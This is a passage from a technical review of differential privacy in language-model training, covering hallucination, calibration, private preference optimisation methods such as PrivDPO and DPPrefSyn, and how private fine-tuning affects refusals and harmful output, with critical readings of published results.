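| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random Wikipedia articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

As in the benchmark comparison, none of the Gemma models is a matched baseline for VaultGemma.

The tie with GPT-2 on science is more surprising, because VaultGemma was probably trained on these articles and GPT-2 cannot have been. GPT-2 is older than the articles, and OpenAI left Wikipedia out of its training data. VaultGemma does beat GPT-2 by 15 points on AI topics, likely because its training data repeats them more often. Thousands of web pages discuss ChatGPT, while very few discuss follicular drug delivery. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment didn't measure how often each topic occurred in VaultGemma's data, but it fits Google's description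 of the model's knowledge.

### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the model's next-token probabilities. They counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability and calculated the "effective vocabulary", the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. Both numbers rose with DP, and they rose more at the stricter privacy budget.

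Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also spreads probability over more tokens. But it always keeps them in the same order, and private training need not. Suppose a model is completing "AlphaEvolve is a …" and has three options (the numbers are invented):

| | coding | video | chess | Effective vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | 64% | 32% | 4% | 2.2 |
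| Same model at double the temperature | 51% | 36% | 13% | 2.6 |
| Equally flat, but reordered | 36% | 51% | 13% | 2.6 |

A user can undo the effect shown in the second row by lowering the temperature. In the third row, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to continue with "video".

To test for reordering, the team compared the sets of tokens that covered 90% of the probability in the private and ordinary models. At ε = 8, the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 on text from pretraining and 0.62 on the new articles. Predictions were flatter on both kinds of text, but only the new articles had more false claims, so flattening alone does not cause the false claims. The overlap may be lower on the new articles simply because the ordinary model had learned them and the private model mostly had not, rather than because noise pushed probability onto wrong answers.

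Raising the ordinary model's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered its science score by 3.7 points with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge. Private training at ε = 8 lowered the score by 3.1 points with the temperature kept at 0.3.

### Why a well-calibrated model makes things up

Ramesh and colleagues connect their results to a theorem that Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved for ordinary models. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, which no rule can predict. A model is calibrated in their sense if, among the facts and falsehoods it generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text is the same. Leaving out two error terms that are usually small, the bound is

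hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration.

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. In the simplified setting, each document contains one fact. The rate closely estimates how often the next document will contain a fact the model has never seen. In the railway example above, 684 of the 1,000 questions concerned a place that came up only once, and the chance that the next question concerns an unseen place is also about 68%. A calibrated model has to give that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. It can't separate the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

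The full bound assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. It subtracts two further error terms, 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) and 7/√n, where n is the number of documents, and it holds with 99% probability. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about unseen facts, the error grows with the size of the training set until the bound is uninformative.

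The bound does not imply that DP increases hallucination. It applies to any training method, and because it subtracts miscalibration, the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees falls if DP makes a model less calibrated. The reasoning behind the bound, however, suggests that DP could increase hallucination. If a private model cannot retain a fact it has seen ten times, that fact is effectively unseen, so the model is missing more facts than the monofact rate implies. Nobody has proved a version of the theorem that covers this case.

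Whether miscalibration helps depends on where the probability goes. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made their models overconfident about facts they had seen and cut hallucination by up to 40%. Ramesh and colleagues adapted this experiment to compare it with noise:

1. They invented facts consisting of a person, a food and a place, such as who ate what where. Of 25,000 combinations, 2,000 counted as true.
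2. They drew 200 true facts and counted how often each word followed another. These counts are the whole model, called a bigram model.
3. They either repeated some of the facts ten times or added random noise to every count, setting negative results to zero.
4. They generated 3,000 new combinations and checked how many were false.

Repetition reduced hallucination modestly and unevenly, while noise increased it steadily. The increase from noise is close to inevitable in this design. The 200 facts contain 400 word pairs, out of 1,625 possible pairs in the right order, so at least 1,225 of the true counts are zero. With noise for ε = 1, about half of those become positive, adding roughly 1,800 false counts to the 400 real ones. Unlike this design, DP-SGD adds noise to parameters that many predictions share and keeps negative values. The bigram result therefore shows that untargeted noise can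 produce falsehoods, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a large model.

### How often a fact must appear

In another experiment, the team trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath". Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes over the training data. The team counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

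| ε | Noise σ | Repetitions per pass needed by pretrained GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 |
| 1,311 | 0.1 | 7 or 30 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 13 and 6 | 0.7 and 1.0 | more than 60, if it can learn them at all |

The paper gives both 7 and 30 for ε = 1,311. Seven is probably right, because the paper contrasts it with 30 for a GPT-2 model that started from random weights. That model learned nothing at the strict privacy budgets.

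Ramesh and colleagues infer that models fine-tuned with a meaningful privacy guarantee will probably not learn facts from sensitive data. Their experiment is too small to support that by itself, with only 580 training records per pass, in batches of 64. If the model was the standard GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the noise at ε = 13 was about 100 times as long as the longest possible average gradient, compared with 0.04 times in VaultGemma's run. The model didn't learn even a fact repeated 60 times, which made up a tenth of the data. On ContinuousBench's news corpus, by contrast, private training began to help at around 600 articles out of 200,000, or 0.3%, so a threshold from one setting doesn't apply to another.

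### Overconfidence in private classifiers

A wrong answer does less harm if the user can see that the model's confidence is low. The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is expected calibration error. Researchers group predictions by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the differences. A model that is always 99% sure and right 83% of the time has an error of 16 percentage points.

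In 2022, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* for RoBERTa-base, a text classifier, at ε = 8. SST-2, QNLI and MNLI are the tests of film reviews and sentence pairs described earlier, and in QQP the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy: ordinary, DP | Calibration error: ordinary | DP | DP with temperature scaling | DP with Platt scaling |
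| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 86.4, 82.8 | 7.0 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| QNLI | 91.4, 85.0 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| QQP | 90.4, 86.9 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| SST-2 | 93.2, 89.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 2.0 |

In every row, the private model's accuracy and calibration error add up to more than 99%, which means it was almost completely sure of nearly every answer, right or wrong. Lower accuracy does not explain this overconfidence, because most of the gap in calibration remained when Zhang and colleagues stopped the ordinary model's training early to match the private model's accuracy.

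Clipping was the main cause of the calibration error. Removing clipping but keeping the noise greatly reduced the error, and looser clipping at the same ε also reduced it, though only slightly for RoBERTa.

A simplified case shows how clipping can make a model overconfident. In a group of similar examples, 83% have the answer "yes", and p is the model's confidence in "yes". Each "yes" example pushes p up with a gradient of size 1 − p, and each "no" example pushes it down with a gradient of size p. These pushes balance at p = 83%, which is well calibrated. Clipping every gradient to at most 0.1 moves the balance to where 0.83 × (1 − p) = 0.17 × 0.1, or about p = 98%. The examples that would correct an overconfident model have the largest gradients, so clipping weakens them most.

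To correct overconfidence, Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 90% of the data and used the other 10% to learn, with DP-SGD, a single number by which to divide the model's scores, a method called temperature scaling. For a yes/no question, a confidence of 99.4% corresponds to a score of 5.1, and dividing by 3.2 gives 1.6, or 83%. Platt scaling is similar but learns a few more numbers. Because no record is in both parts of the data, the whole procedure has the same ε as each step. The two methods cut calibration error 3.1-fold on average over seven text and image tasks, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The recalibrated models were still badly overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of text, as ordinary models often were.

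Newer work on calibration under DP has mostly tested small image classifiers. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) tested private training methods on handwritten digits. DP-SGD had a calibration error of 3.4 points at ε = 0.5 and 2.3 at ε = 8, and the paper's own clipping rule lowered these to 3.0 and 2.0. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) adapts temperature scaling to data spread over many users' devices. Limiting each user's influence on the shared temperature improved calibration when the temperature was fitted over 5 to 30 rounds, but worsened it with a single round.

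The overconfidence in these results is compatible with private GPT-J's flatter predictions, because predictions can become flatter and still be more confident than their accuracy warrants. GPT-J's predictions were flatter than those of a model that had trained on the same articles 15 times. Ramesh and colleagues measured how widely the model spread probability, but not whether its confidence matched its accuracy, so the calibration of privately trained chatbots remains an open question. Temperature scaling could lower such a model's confidence that AlphaEvolve is a video game, but it would leave "video" as the top answer.

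### Teaching a private model to say "I don't know"

If private models mostly fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses, the obvious remedy is to train them not to guess. This already helps ordinary models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for answering "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the persistence of guessing largely to standard tests, most of which penalise "I don't know". If so, much of the inaccuracy that seems to result from private training comes from guessing that ordinary post-training also fails to remove.

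Nobody appears to have tried such training on a privately trained language model. Ramesh and colleagues expect that it could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. It would work only if the model's confidence differed between facts it has learned and its guesses. The nearest evidence, from classifiers that can decline to answer, is discouraging. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, 2023) found that DP made these classifiers worse at choosing when to decline. They could match the accuracy of ordinary models only by leaving many more questions unanswered, and the number rose as ε fell. *PEARL* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2026) is slightly more encouraging, but it studied a different setting, in which a model looks up private documents and the noise protects its answers instead of its training. A measure of conflict inside that model correlated with hallucination, so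 some sign of hallucination may remain detectable despite the noise.

A fair test would give the same "I don't know" training to a private model and an ordinary one, then compare their errors when both answer the same share of questions. The training questions could come from public sources without weakening the privacy guarantee. Questions drawn from the private records would show more directly which of the new facts the model had missed, but using them would require its own privacy guarantee.

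## Experiments on learning from human preferences under privacy

Developers use preference training to teach a model many of its habits, including when to say "I don't know". The training records can reveal a good deal about people. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's who asks a chatbot about switching drugs. The record contains no name, but very few people fit the description.

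A person's choice between two answers can be sensitive even when the question is harmless. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, point out that ratings of political commentary reveal a citizen's values, and that a lawyer's rating of a legal answer may reflect privileged work. One choice reveals little, but forty choices on political questions could show fairly reliably how somebody votes.

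### How preferences train a model

Each record contains a question x, the answer y_w that a person preferred and the answer y_l that they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(x, y). The developer assumes that people prefer y_w with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so if y_w scores two points higher than y_l, 88% of people would be expected to choose it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO, then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model.

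Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and minimises this loss for each record:

L = −log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a particular answer, π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The quantity inside the large brackets is the reward margin. At the start, the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.626.

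For these records, the privacy unit can be a label, a whole record or a user:

| Protected unit | What the guarantee leaves unprotected | Usual method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One label | The question and both answers | Randomise the label |
| One whole record | Patterns across one person's records | DP-SGD |
| All of one user's records | Facts that several users share | Limit each user's total influence and add noise |

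Label privacy suits paid annotators who compare machine-written answers to public questions. The engineer with Parkinson's needs protection for the whole record, and someone who chats every day needs user-level protection. Few methods offer user-level protection. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes one from 2025, AUP-RLHF, which protects all of a user's labels but none of the text.

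### Flipping labels at random

The simplest way to protect a label is randomised response, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s. The developer keeps each label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise, so nobody who sees the result can be sure what the annotator chose.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 people prefer answer A. At ε = 1, flipping changes 27% of the labels, and A ends up with about 592 votes. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 200 votes to 92, or 46% of its original size. The developer knows the flipping rate and can correct for this by dividing the lead by 0.46. But the division also magnifies the random error about 2.2 times. Because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, restoring the original precision takes about 4.7 times as many.

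| ε | Labels flipped | Signal left | Labels needed for the same precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 38% | 24% | 16.7 times as many |
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 12% | 76% | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 2% | 96% | 1.1 times |

The protection weakens quickly for people who supply many labels. If a woman gives 40 labels and always prefers the left-leaning answer, about 29 of them will still be for the left-leaning answer after flipping at ε = 1, so anyone who sees her labels can tell her political leaning.

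### PrivDPO

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026; a different Jiang) adds randomness inside the training step. The DPO gradient for one record is −β·ψ·v, where v is the direction that makes y_w more likely relative to y_l, and ψ = σ(−margin) is a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the model still favours the rejected answer. Reversing the label changes ψ to ψ − 1 and leaves v unchanged, so the two possible gradients lie on a line determined by the text alone. If the text is public, only the coefficient of v needs protection.

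PrivDPO handles each record as follows:

1. Calculate ψ, which is 0.5 at the start of training.
2. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), replace it with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1).
3. Otherwise, replace it with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).
4. Update the model as in ordinary DPO.

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the new value is 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in 27%. The negative values push the model in the wrong direction, but the average is still exactly 0.5.

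This is closer to randomised response than Jiang and colleagues suggest. Suppose a developer flips the labels and corrects for it by training on

(e^ε·L(label as recorded) − L(opposite label)) / (e^ε − 1).

A few lines of algebra give exactly the values in steps 2 and 3. The equivalence is useful because an annotator's own device could flip the label once, and the developer would never hold the true label. Further passes over the flipped labels would then cause no further privacy loss, whereas PrivDPO draws new randomness on each pass, so its ε values add up.

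The paper's randomised-response baseline leaves out the correction. The table gives reward accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs on which training raised the preferred answer's probability more than the rejected one's. The data is HH, a set of 161,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless, and the figures combine results for both goals.

| | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
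| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected flipping, ε = 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Uncorrected flipping, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. At ε = 1, PrivDPO keeps 78% to 92% of ordinary DPO's gain over that baseline, and at ε = 0.5 it keeps 55% to 69%. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic of flipped labels, since 161,000 labels at ε = 1 are worth about 34,000 exact ones, which is still a large number.

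Jiang and colleagues put more weight on the average reward margin, which at ε = 0.5 was about four times as large with PrivDPO as with uncorrected flipping. This comparison overstates PrivDPO's advantage, because flipping leaves a quarter of the signal, so uncorrected margins should shrink about fourfold even if the model ranks the answers just as well. Accuracy differed by only 0.8 to 2.3 points between the two methods.

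The team also had GPT-4.1 compare the models' answers, all at ε = 0.5. The ranges below cover the same three models, and a win rate of 50% is a tie.

| PrivDPO's win rate against | HH (helpful and harmless) | TL;DR (summaries) | UltraFeedback (mainly helpfulness and honesty) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model without preference training | 61–75% | 72–86% | 61–72% |
| Uncorrected flipping | 58–70% | 59–79% | 56–67% |
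| Ordinary DPO | 40–49% | 43–49% | 49–50% |

PrivDPO also won 55% to 67% of comparisons with two variants that used older kinds of unbiased noise. It came closest to ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback and lost to it most clearly on HH with Pythia, where it won 40% of comparisons. Nearly all these results come from one random seed. The comparison with ordinary DPO also does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the two methods had different first stages of training. Ordinary DPO's first stage used only the preferred answers, while PrivDPO's had to use both answers equally to avoid revealing the labels.

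Reward accuracy for larger Qwen models at ε = 0.5 was 63.2% with 7 billion parameters, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion. These models won more than 70% of comparisons with versions that had no preference training. The results show that the method works on large models, but the paper gives no ordinary-DPO results at these sizes, so the loss in performance from privacy can't be measured.

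The noise did stop the models from memorising labels. Jiang and colleagues used each model's probabilities to guess which answer in a pair was preferred. With ordinary DPO, training improved these guesses by 7 to 10 points more on the training pairs than on new ones. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was less than one point.

### Protecting the whole record

If the question itself is private, the developer usually has to go back to DP-SGD. In 2023, Wu and colleagues added noise at each stage of RLHF and adapted PPO so they could calculate the privacy loss. Cho and Sun note the drawback that the stages use the same preference data, so the developer has to split either the data or the privacy budget between them.

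In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced DP-SGD with a private version of AdamW, a common optimiser for language models. A public reward model scored answers to 300 prompts covering facts, reasoning, summaries and creative writing, with no separate measure of harmlessness. Llama 8B trained with DPO scored 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.70 at ε = 2, 1.88 at ε = 3 and 1.87 without privacy. With DP-SGD it scored 1.69 at ε = 3 and 1.65 without privacy, so most of AdamW's advantage is unrelated to the noise added for privacy.

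I would not rely on these scores, which appear to show that privacy does not worsen results from ε = 3 upwards. At ε = 0 a model can learn nothing from the data, so every method should score about the same, but the reported scores range from 1.49 to 1.60. Most methods also did worse at ε = 1 than at ε = 0. By the paper's formula, the noise in each parameter at ε = 3 would be about seven times the maximum length of the whole gradient, which should have prevented any learning.

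Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result. With DP-SGD at ε = 16, Qwen2.5 3B learned almost nothing from HH. Its loss fell from 0.693 to 0.688, compared with 0.62 for ordinary DPO, and its reward accuracy was 55% instead of 64%. Training also took six times as long. But the batches held only 64 records, so across three billion parameters the noise vector was about 300 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. The experiment shows that DP-SGD fails with small batches, but it is weak evidence about how whole-record protection performs when done well.

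Cho and Sun's solution is to learn something much smaller from the private data:

1. Run each question and answer through a frozen public model, Gemma 2B, and take its internal numbers as features.
2. Use DP-SGD to learn one weight per feature. The weighted sum is the reward.
3. For a new question, have the public model write several answers and return the one with the highest reward.

Only the second step learns from the private labels, so the third adds no privacy loss. As with LoRA, training fewer weights reduces the total noise. Clipping also does less damage because the features and gradients are limited in size, whereas DPO's gradients can become very large when an answer is improbable.

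Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 HH pairs and tested how often each method ranked the preferred answer higher:

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model, then private PPO-style training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The rows use different scores. For the last two, Cho and Sun compared the total probability that the trained model gave each answer, without subtracting the starting model's. Long answers have low total probabilities, so this score depends partly on length, and the untrained Gemma might do about as well. The table also has no result without privacy. Still, the reward model's accuracy barely changes with ε, which suggests that its simplicity limits it more than the noise does. Its 58.9% at ε = 0.5 is also in the same range as PrivDPO's 57% to 61%, although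 PrivDPO protects only the label. (The models and test pairs differ.)

The advantage of Cho and Sun's method over private DPO depended on how far the trained policy was allowed to move from its starting point. In a simulation with seven features and 1,000 records at ε = 1, under a tight limit, their method closed 57% of the gap between the untrained policy and the best possible one, while private DPO made the gap almost five times as large. The two did about equally well under a moderate limit, and private DPO did better under a loose limit when there were only 100 records.

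### Is DPO's signal too weak for noise?

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar suspect that DPO is unusually sensitive to the noise added for privacy. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients for two answers. When the answers are similar, these two gradients largely cancel, but the noise stays the same size. They conjecture that noise can swamp the signal early in training, and that the number of preference pairs needed grows in proportion to d/(ε²Δ²), where d is the number of trained parameters and Δ is the smallest reward margin in the data.

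Nobody has proved this, and the three researchers leave it as an open problem. The formula needs some correction before it can be proved, because every margin is zero at the start of training, which would make the required number of pairs infinite. Their experiment, with a 16-million-parameter model and 120 preference pairs, was too small to settle the question.

Gao and Yang's results count against a strong version of the conjecture. They trained Pythia 2.8B on real preference data with DP-SGD, using half the records to train the model to imitate the preferred answers and half for DPO. At ε = 0.5, the DPO stage raised the win rate on summaries from 21% to 60%, compared with 24% to 65% without privacy. On HH, where the judge considered helpfulness and harmlessness together, the win rate rose from 30% to 35% with privacy and from 32% to 39% without.

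Oddly, DPO worked here at ε = 0.5, although Jiang and colleagues saw it fail on the same Pythia model at ε = 16. Tuning may be the reason. Gao and Yang tried six learning rates and chose one 20 times as high as that of Jiang and colleagues, who kept the ordinary DPO rate and varied only the clipping limit. A direct test of the conjecture would be to train one model privately on preferred answers alone and another on pairs, with the same noise and equal tuning effort.

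### Synthetic preferences

Gao and Yang's main proposal, DPPrefSyn, avoids training the language model on private records at all. It learns what people prefer and then applies those preferences to public questions:

1. Convert each private question-and-answer text into a list of numbers with a public model, and subtract the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's.
2. Compress the differences to 20 numbers and sort them into five groups with similar tastes, using private versions of standard methods.
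3. Train a simple reward model for each group with DP-SGD.
4. Have a public chatbot write five answers to each public question.
5. Pick a group at random, with larger groups more likely, and let its reward model choose the best and worst answers. These become the preferred and rejected answers in a synthetic record.

One detail needs fixing: the printed algorithm uses the exact size of each group, and the privacy proof sets aside no budget for that.

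In the main experiment, a Llama 7B chatbot wrote the answers and Pythia 2.8B learned from them. GPT-4o then compared Pythia's answers with the ones people had preferred in the test data. These are Pythia's win rates:

| Training data | OpenAssistant (helpfulness) | HH (helpfulness and harmlessness together) | TL;DR (summary quality) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| Real, ε = 0.5 | 5.7% | 35.0% | 59.7% |
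| Real, no privacy | 8.2% | 38.7% | 64.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 0.5, imitation only | 9.0% | 54.9% | 61.9% |
| Synthetic, ε = 0.5, imitation and DPO | 9.9% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
| Synthetic, no privacy, imitation and DPO | 12.4% | 57.5% | 72.2% |

Private synthetic data beat real data without privacy on all three tasks. Noise can't explain the improvement, so it probably came from the public chatbot. On HH, Pythia gained 43 points at ε = 0.5, and all but 0.2 of them came from imitating the chatbot's chosen answers, before DPO began. ContinuousBench avoids this confound by using the same base model as generator and learner.

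The chatbot and the public questions are the same at every ε, so the improvement from ε = 0.5 to no privacy must come from the private preferences. It is about 2.5 points on OpenAssistant and HH and 4.7 on TL;DR. The preferences' full contribution is probably larger, since the version at ε = 0.5 also learned from them.

Changing the chatbot matters far more. On OpenAssistant, Gao and Yang trained three newer models with answers from two different chatbots:

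| Model in training | Real data, no privacy | Real data, ε = 4 | Synthetic from Qwen3 4B, ε = 4 | Synthetic from Llama 3 8B, ε = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.4% | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 33.9% | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.1% | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

For Qwen3 4B, switching chatbots changes the win rate by 35 points, while removing the privacy noise changes it by less than one point. With Llama 3 as the chatbot, training on synthetic data gives worse results than training privately on the real data for two of the three models.

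Gao and Yang report that DPPrefSyn still beat private training on real data when both used the same questions or the same answer generator. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. To isolate the value of the private preferences, a researcher could keep the rest of the procedure but choose the "preferred" answer at random or with a reward model trained only on public data.

The attack results have a similar weakness. Membership inference against Qwen3 4B had an AUC of 0.70 after training on real data at ε = 4 and about 0.51 after training on synthetic data, whether or not the synthetic data was made with noise. The language model is not trained on the private text with either kind of synthetic data, so this attack can't show how much protection the noise adds.

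### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

Gao and Yang asked the judge in their HH comparisons which answer was "more helpful and harmless", and Jiang and colleagues also used a single judgement for both qualities. A combined score can hide a change in either one. If half the test questions are harmless and half are dangerous, a model that wins 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second gets the same 50% as a model that wins half of each. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the original dataset were collected separately, so researchers could report the two results without training another model.

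The other tests mostly measure helpfulness or the quality of summaries, and none of these experiments gives a separate figure for harmlessness. The evidence that label privacy preserves most of the benefit of preference training therefore applies to helpfulness, or to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Cho and Sun include one example involving a refusal. A user in the HH dataset asks for a company founder's phone number, and the annotator preferred the answer that withheld it. The private reward model selected an answer with an invented phone number when the public model wrote two or four candidates, and a refusal when it wrote eight, 16 or 32. The private training did not teach the public model to refuse, so the method could return a refusal only when one was among the public model's candidates.

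## Tests of refusal and harmful output in privately trained models

A chatbot fine-tuned with differential privacy (DP) may keep more of its refusals than it would after ordinary fine-tuning, because clipping and noise limit how much a model learns from new data. But if the private data is meant to teach the model what to refuse, the same limits could stop it from learning that. Only one published comparison appears to have measured refusals in the same language model trained with and without DP, and it tests neither prediction well.

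### Why refusals might survive, or never form

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even when the data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of general questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They gave the models 440 harmful requests, including threats, fraud and unqualified medical advice. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more of the requests than the originals.

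The team also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmful compliance then rose far less, and after one pass over one of the datasets it fell. The loss of refusals seems to come mostly from learning new material rather than from fine-tuning itself. If so, a privately trained model should lose fewer refusals, because it learns less.

Protecting refusals would be a modest benefit if the model also learned little about the new task. As in Mivule's experiment, a fairer baseline would be an ordinary model whose training stopped early. Private training may not even protect refusals, since DP-SGD did little to preserve Gemma 2B's general ability in the experiment by Das and colleagues.

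One argument for the opposite prediction is that a private dataset may contain very few safety examples. Suppose 200 of 200,000 customer conversations show an employee refusing a dangerous request. On ContinuousBench, 200 articles in a corpus of that size were usually too few for a privately trained model to learn a new fact. Refusals should be easier to learn, because the 200 examples have similar wording and most chatbots already know how to refuse. But the other 199,800 conversations, in which the employee helped, would still train the model to help.

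Clipping makes this competition harder, for the same reason that it makes private classifiers overconfident. Suppose the training data contains answers to 90% of a group of requests that look alike to the model, and refusals to the other 10%. Without clipping, the model would learn to refuse about 10% of them. With gradients clipped to 0.1, as in the earlier example, it would refuse only about 1%. Real models have many more parameters than the one in this example, but the same bias could make a private model too willing to answer.

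### Measuring refusals

Measuring refusal calibration requires at least the share of harmful requests that a model answers and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second. Tests of over-refusal use harmless questions with alarming wording, such as "How do I kill a computer process?"

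Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones. If private training changes these figures to 30% and 10%, the model has become more permissive, which a developer might be able to correct with a stricter instruction. If they change to 30% and 30%, the model has become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, which a stricter instruction will not fix.

Toxicity, the third common measure, is an automatic estimate of how offensive a text is. It can't replace the other two, because polite instructions for poisoning somebody may score low. Fraser and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made Mistral's responses to requests for hate speech more toxic on average, while the Llama model's average changed much less even though it complied with more harmful requests overall. The automatic judge sometimes counted essentially harmless responses as compliance.

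### A Llama model fine-tuned on court records

The direct evidence on differential privacy comes from a large set of tests published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Researchers tested 32 models that developers had modified to reduce one of three risks (harmful output, bias or privacy leaks) to see whether the change affected the other two. In 77.1% of 166 checks, they found a statistically significant side effect, usually for the worse.

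This figure is weak evidence about DP, because only one of the 32 models had DP training. The other ten models modified for privacy had gone through "unlearning", which trains a finished model to forget chosen data. Even a tiny difference could also count as significant, because the researchers repeated each test five times on the same models and some models got exactly the same score every time.

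The DP model is Llama 2 7B fine-tuned with ε = 8 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The baseline was trained without DP for four passes over the same cases, so the two are much more closely matched than VaultGemma and Gemma 3. The table also includes Llama 2 7B without this fine-tuning. Scores run from 0 to 1, and according to the researchers, higher is worse in every row.

| Test | Plain Llama 2 | Court records, no DP | Court records, ε = 8 |
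| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests answered | 0.691 | 0.728 | 0.851 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.855 |
| Toxicity of responses to attacks | 0.210 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| Requests for biased content answered | 0.360 | 0.537 | 0.720 |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.162 |
| Failure to recognise stereotypes | 0.455 | 0.567 | 0.569 |

Taken at face value, the first two rows show clearly worse refusal calibration, since the private model answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones.

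However, the second row is probably the wrong way round. Plain Llama 2 has had no training in refusing, so it is unlikely to refuse 80% of harmless requests. In the same column, a model based on Llama 2's chat version, which Meta did train to refuse, scores only 0.105. Across all 18 models in the researchers' table, the over-refusal score also rises with the share of harmful requests answered, with a correlation of 0.94. We would expect it to fall, since a model that answers more harmful requests usually refuses fewer harmless ones. In the same researchers' newer experiments, the correlation across 14 models is −0.94.

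The simplest explanation is that the column for the older models gives the share of harmless requests *answered*, though nobody has confirmed such an error. If so, the private model answered more requests of both kinds than the ordinary model did, with harmful requests rising from 73% to 85% and harmless ones from 80% to 86%. Answering both kinds at almost the same rate would be a bad result, but the ordinary model's rates were only seven points apart.

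This comparison has a more basic problem as a test of the two predictions: the models' names suggest that both started from plain Llama 2, which continues text and has no safety training. Plain Llama 2 had no trained refusals for the noise to preserve, and training on court cases is unlikely to teach a model when to refuse a user. When such a model doesn't answer a harmful request, it may have drifted off the subject, and an automatic judge may count that as a refusal. The result does show that private fine-tuning doesn't always keep behaviour close to the starting point, because the private model ended up further from plain Llama 2 on harmful requests than the ordinary one did.

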